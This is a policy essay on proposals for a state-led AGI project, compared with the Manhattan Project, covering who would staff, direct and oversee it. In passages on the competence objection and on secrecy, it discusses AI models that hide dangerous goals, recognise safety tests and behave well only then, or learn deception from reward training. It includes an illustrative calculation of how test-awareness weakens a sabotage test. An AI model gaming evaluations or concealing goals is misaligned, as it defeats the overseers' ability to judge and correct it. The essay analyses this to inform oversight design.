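After a year, the mission has made more awards than discoveries, as expected for a ten-year program. One early result comes from Oak Ridge, where researchers connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes changes to computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, who works on the project, said it cut some tasks from months or even years to days (MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). Experts still have to test the code before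 anyone uses it, and Hernandez's team had to define carefully what counted as an improvement.

Working on the mission teaches some of the skills needed to oversee AI, but not all of them. A physicist who has learned to check an AI system's chemistry work could help CAISI write a test like DualChem, but might not be able to catch a model hiding its goals. The mission is also piloting a four-year doctoral fellowship that combines AI with a scientific field, but its first graduates are years away. Some lawmakers have considered having Congress move CAISI into the Energy Department. CAISI's testers would then share a department with a program that relies on free computing and models from companies whose models they test, including Google.

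### Proposals for a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, popularized the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his chapter *IV. The Project*, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and the government takes charge because no startup can defend itself against all-out foreign espionage. He imagines the research being done at a secure site by a few hundred researchers from the companies rather than by officials, under an arrangement with the Pentagon something like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. His plan therefore assumes that the companies' best people would join and that the national security agencies could direct them.

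Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of the political developments Aschenbrenner predicted had not happened by May 2026. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create the project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or later. Earlier in 2026, during his contract dispute with Anthropic, Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act.

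In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urges Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon would also give the work a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. This closely resembles the priority Groves obtained in 1942, but the recommendation has no equivalent of Groves. The commission assumes that company staff will do the work and does not say who in government would direct them or judge the results.

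Other writers start from the companies' poor security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory and argues that this cannot continue. The public cannot check the claim. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) asks what safeguards Washington should build into a single project that it controls directly and might create using the Defense Production Act. Officials would need much more technical competence for direct control than for Aschenbrenner's contracts, because they would have to give technical orders as well as buy technical work.

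The most skeptical treatment is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They tentatively conclude that merging all Western AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, and they think anyone confident that it would be good is mistaken. A single project could pool every company's computing, but it would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China into speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson do not say who would staff or run the project, but they note that a merger would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as developers secretly training a model to serve one person.

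Forethought, a research organization, has since published a detailed plan for an international version, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the body through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Nine founding countries would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would ban other frontier training. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

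Those major decisions include when to deploy a model and what limits to put on the document that describes how it should behave. The draft treaty has an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived, but it leaves the vote on alignment to the governments' representatives, who would presumably be mostly diplomats or other generalist officials. Forethought's plan lists incompetence, which could lead to humans losing control of AI, among the risks of a more bureaucratic project.

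### The competence objection

Critics of a state-led project can extend that risk by arguing that officials who cannot judge whether a model is aligned will set the wrong milestones. Contractors would then decide in practice what to build and when it is safe, with the government's money and authority behind them. Each step is plausible, but none follows automatically from the one before.

Most generalist officials cannot judge alignment on their own. Some confuse it with political neutrality, and even a well-briefed official could not find the weak point in a developer's safety report as METR's reviewers did. But Groves could not have checked the calculations for the plutonium bomb either. He relied on Conant and Tolman, and a government could appoint similar advisers.

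Groves also had a clear way to tell whether his project had succeeded, which an AGI project would lack. When the scientists tested the plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, anyone watching could see that it worked. A model that behaves well in a test may be aligned, or it may have recognized that it was being tested. Specialists can judge arguments about alignment better than officials can, but they don't yet have a test that would settle them. The problem the critics describe is therefore a gap in the science as well as a failing of bureaucrats.

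This makes milestones harder to set. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. They have a test that catches 90% of such models if the models do not recognize it, and they promise to approve any model that passes. If harmless models always pass, then

**chance that a model which passed is dangerous = (prior × miss rate) ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)**

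where the prior is the 10% they started with and the miss rate is the share of dangerous models that pass. With a miss rate of 10%, the answer is about 1%, which might justify approval.

Dangerous models might behave well whenever they recognize the test. In AISI's trial, Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the simulated conversation 80% of the time, the score it would get by recognizing the simulation 60% of the time and guessing otherwise. If dangerous models recognized the test 60% of the time and behaved well whenever they did, the test would miss 64% of them, and a model that passed would have an almost 7% chance of being dangerous. Officials who wrote "passes the sabotage test" into a contract would believe they had cut the risk by nine-tenths when they had cut it by about a third. Apart from AISI's 80%, these numbers are only illustrative.

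Officials can also set a bad milestone even when they have good advice. The US-China commission described AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task." A contractor could meet that definition with a model that nobody can control. Even the Genesis Mission, which has a scientist in charge, has a goal that will be hard to measure. Gil wants to double the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that Americans spend on research each year, but economists disagree about how to measure research productivity. A vague target does little harm in chip design projects, but in an AGI project it would let the contractor claim success.

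The last step, that contractors will decide in practice, has the most evidence. The FAA let Boeing's engineers review most of the 737 MAX. NASA put astronauts on the Moon with a mostly contracted workforce, and contractors now make up about 75% of its staff. Its administrator said in 2026 that he was surprised to find the agency had lost or outsourced some of its core skills (ISS Tracker's *Jared Isaacman on rebuilding, Artemis and what he's learned*). But the Manhattan Project used contractors even more heavily, and Groves stayed in charge. He could cut off a line of work, replace a company or build a second plant using a different method. Contractors take over when the government has nobody else to turn to, and with AGI it would have three or four companies to choose from at most.

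Officials who are too poorly informed to run an AGI project may also be too poorly informed to regulate several private ones. Hadshar and Davidson similarly say that both options depend heavily on the government doing a good job. Mistakes would probably do more harm in a single project, where the official who misses a flaw might also be the only customer. With several private projects, a regulator who misses a flaw in one company's model may hear about it from a competitor.

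### Hiring the laboratories, a technical chief and rival teams

Supporters of a state-led project could reply that the government should hire whole laboratories, as the Army in effect did. Researchers would keep their managers, colleagues and salaries, and the government would not have to recruit them one at a time. Money would not be a serious obstacle. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan and Apollo programs each peaked at about 0.4% of US economic output, which would now be about $100 billion a year. Five hundred researchers at $1 million each would cost $500 million, or 0.5% of that $100 billion. Federal law caps the pay that agencies reimburse for a contractor's employee at well under $1 million, but allows exceptions for scientists and engineers.

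Teams do sometimes move together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A government's ability to recruit a laboratory's staff may therefore depend on whether it has the leaders' support. Hiring an entire laboratory would not help officials judge its work, and it would bring the people who make the safety claims into the project and give them even more influence over it.

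A technical chief with real authority would help with that. The chief could refuse a milestone like "passes the sabotage test," or ask for a different experiment when the contractor's evidence was weak. Few people have the necessary knowledge, and almost all of them have worked for the companies. Collin Burns seems to have lost his job at CAISI because of that background. A president who wanted an AI equivalent of Groves would have to tolerate such a background and, harder still, protect the chief when the chief called for slowing down.

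One chief can also be wrong, and Groves hedged against this by paying for several methods of making bomb material at once, since nobody knew which would work. In 1952 the government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at each came to review the other's designs. An AGI project could likewise keep two teams and reward each for finding faults in the other's models. Generalist officials, who cannot tell whether a safety argument is right, could then notice when the two teams disagree and ask why.

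I find rival teams the most persuasive of these replies because they make the officials' job easier instead of requiring better officials. But two teams would split the computing power that a merger was supposed to pool, and might race each other, as Hadshar and Davidson warn. They could also agree for bad reasons if both used the same methods or hoped to work for each other later, so some of the reviewers should work outside the project.

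That would mean keeping CAISI and AISI independent, even though the leaders of a large project would be tempted to hire their staff. An AGI project could absorb CAISI's small staff in a month. Combining development and oversight has caused problems before. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress, concerned about the conflict, split it up in the mid-1970s.

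### Clearances, foreigners and refusals

A secret project has to investigate everyone it hires. Wellerstein points out that by 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month to check names for the military, and that Hanford and Oak Ridge turned away a huge number of applicants. Groves made exceptions for people he could not replace. Army security officers distrusted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, because of his links to communists, but Groves ordered them to clear him in July 1943, months after the laboratory opened.

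Clearances still take months. At the pace AISI estimated, frontier capabilities would nearly triple during a six-month wait, and a researcher who spent that time away from the work would fall far behind. Letting people start before their checks are complete would save time but increase the risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

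The government accepted foreigners in the 1940s because it could not have built the bomb as quickly without them. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was still an Italian citizen when it started up in December 1942. American AI depends on foreigners too. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated that in 2022 about as many leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. Many have since become citizens, but those who have not are generally ineligible for US security clearances, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic covered even the company's own foreign staff. A project that hired a whole team and then applied the same rule would lose part of that team. Forethought's international plan would ease this problem for people from member countries, but China would not be a founding member.

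Secrecy also makes the work harder for those who are cleared. According to We Are The Mighty's *The insane costs of the first atomic bombs*, the Army split the bomb project across many sites so that most workers would not know what they were making, which made the project more expensive and complex. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge, where workers were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. They could make the plant safe only after Oppenheimer insisted that the Army tell them about the risk. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer let scientists from different groups discuss their work despite Groves' misgivings.

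Alignment work would suffer badly if teams could not share information. The people who reward a model for good answers may accidentally teach it to deceive, and only a team running different tests may notice. To find the cause, the testers would need to see how their colleagues had trained the model. AISI's researchers already have trouble getting that information from companies. A project that treated its training methods as its most valuable secret might share no more of them with its own safety staff.

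Some of the best people may refuse to join a national program. Lise Meitner, who helped to discover nuclear fission, refused to work on the bomb. The Army planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected, and the Army agreed to keep the laboratory civilian during its experimental stage. Bacher joined, but told Oppenheimer to treat his acceptance as a resignation on the day the laboratory became military. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb.

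AI researchers have less reason to join a government project than the Manhattan Project's physicists did. No war has interrupted their careers, their employers pay them more than any government would, and many disagree about whether racing China is wise. Forethought thinks the most talented Americans might be reluctant to work for a government project and more willing to join an international one. A president could use the Defense Production Act to make a company accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, but the act excludes employment contracts, so the company's researchers could still resign.
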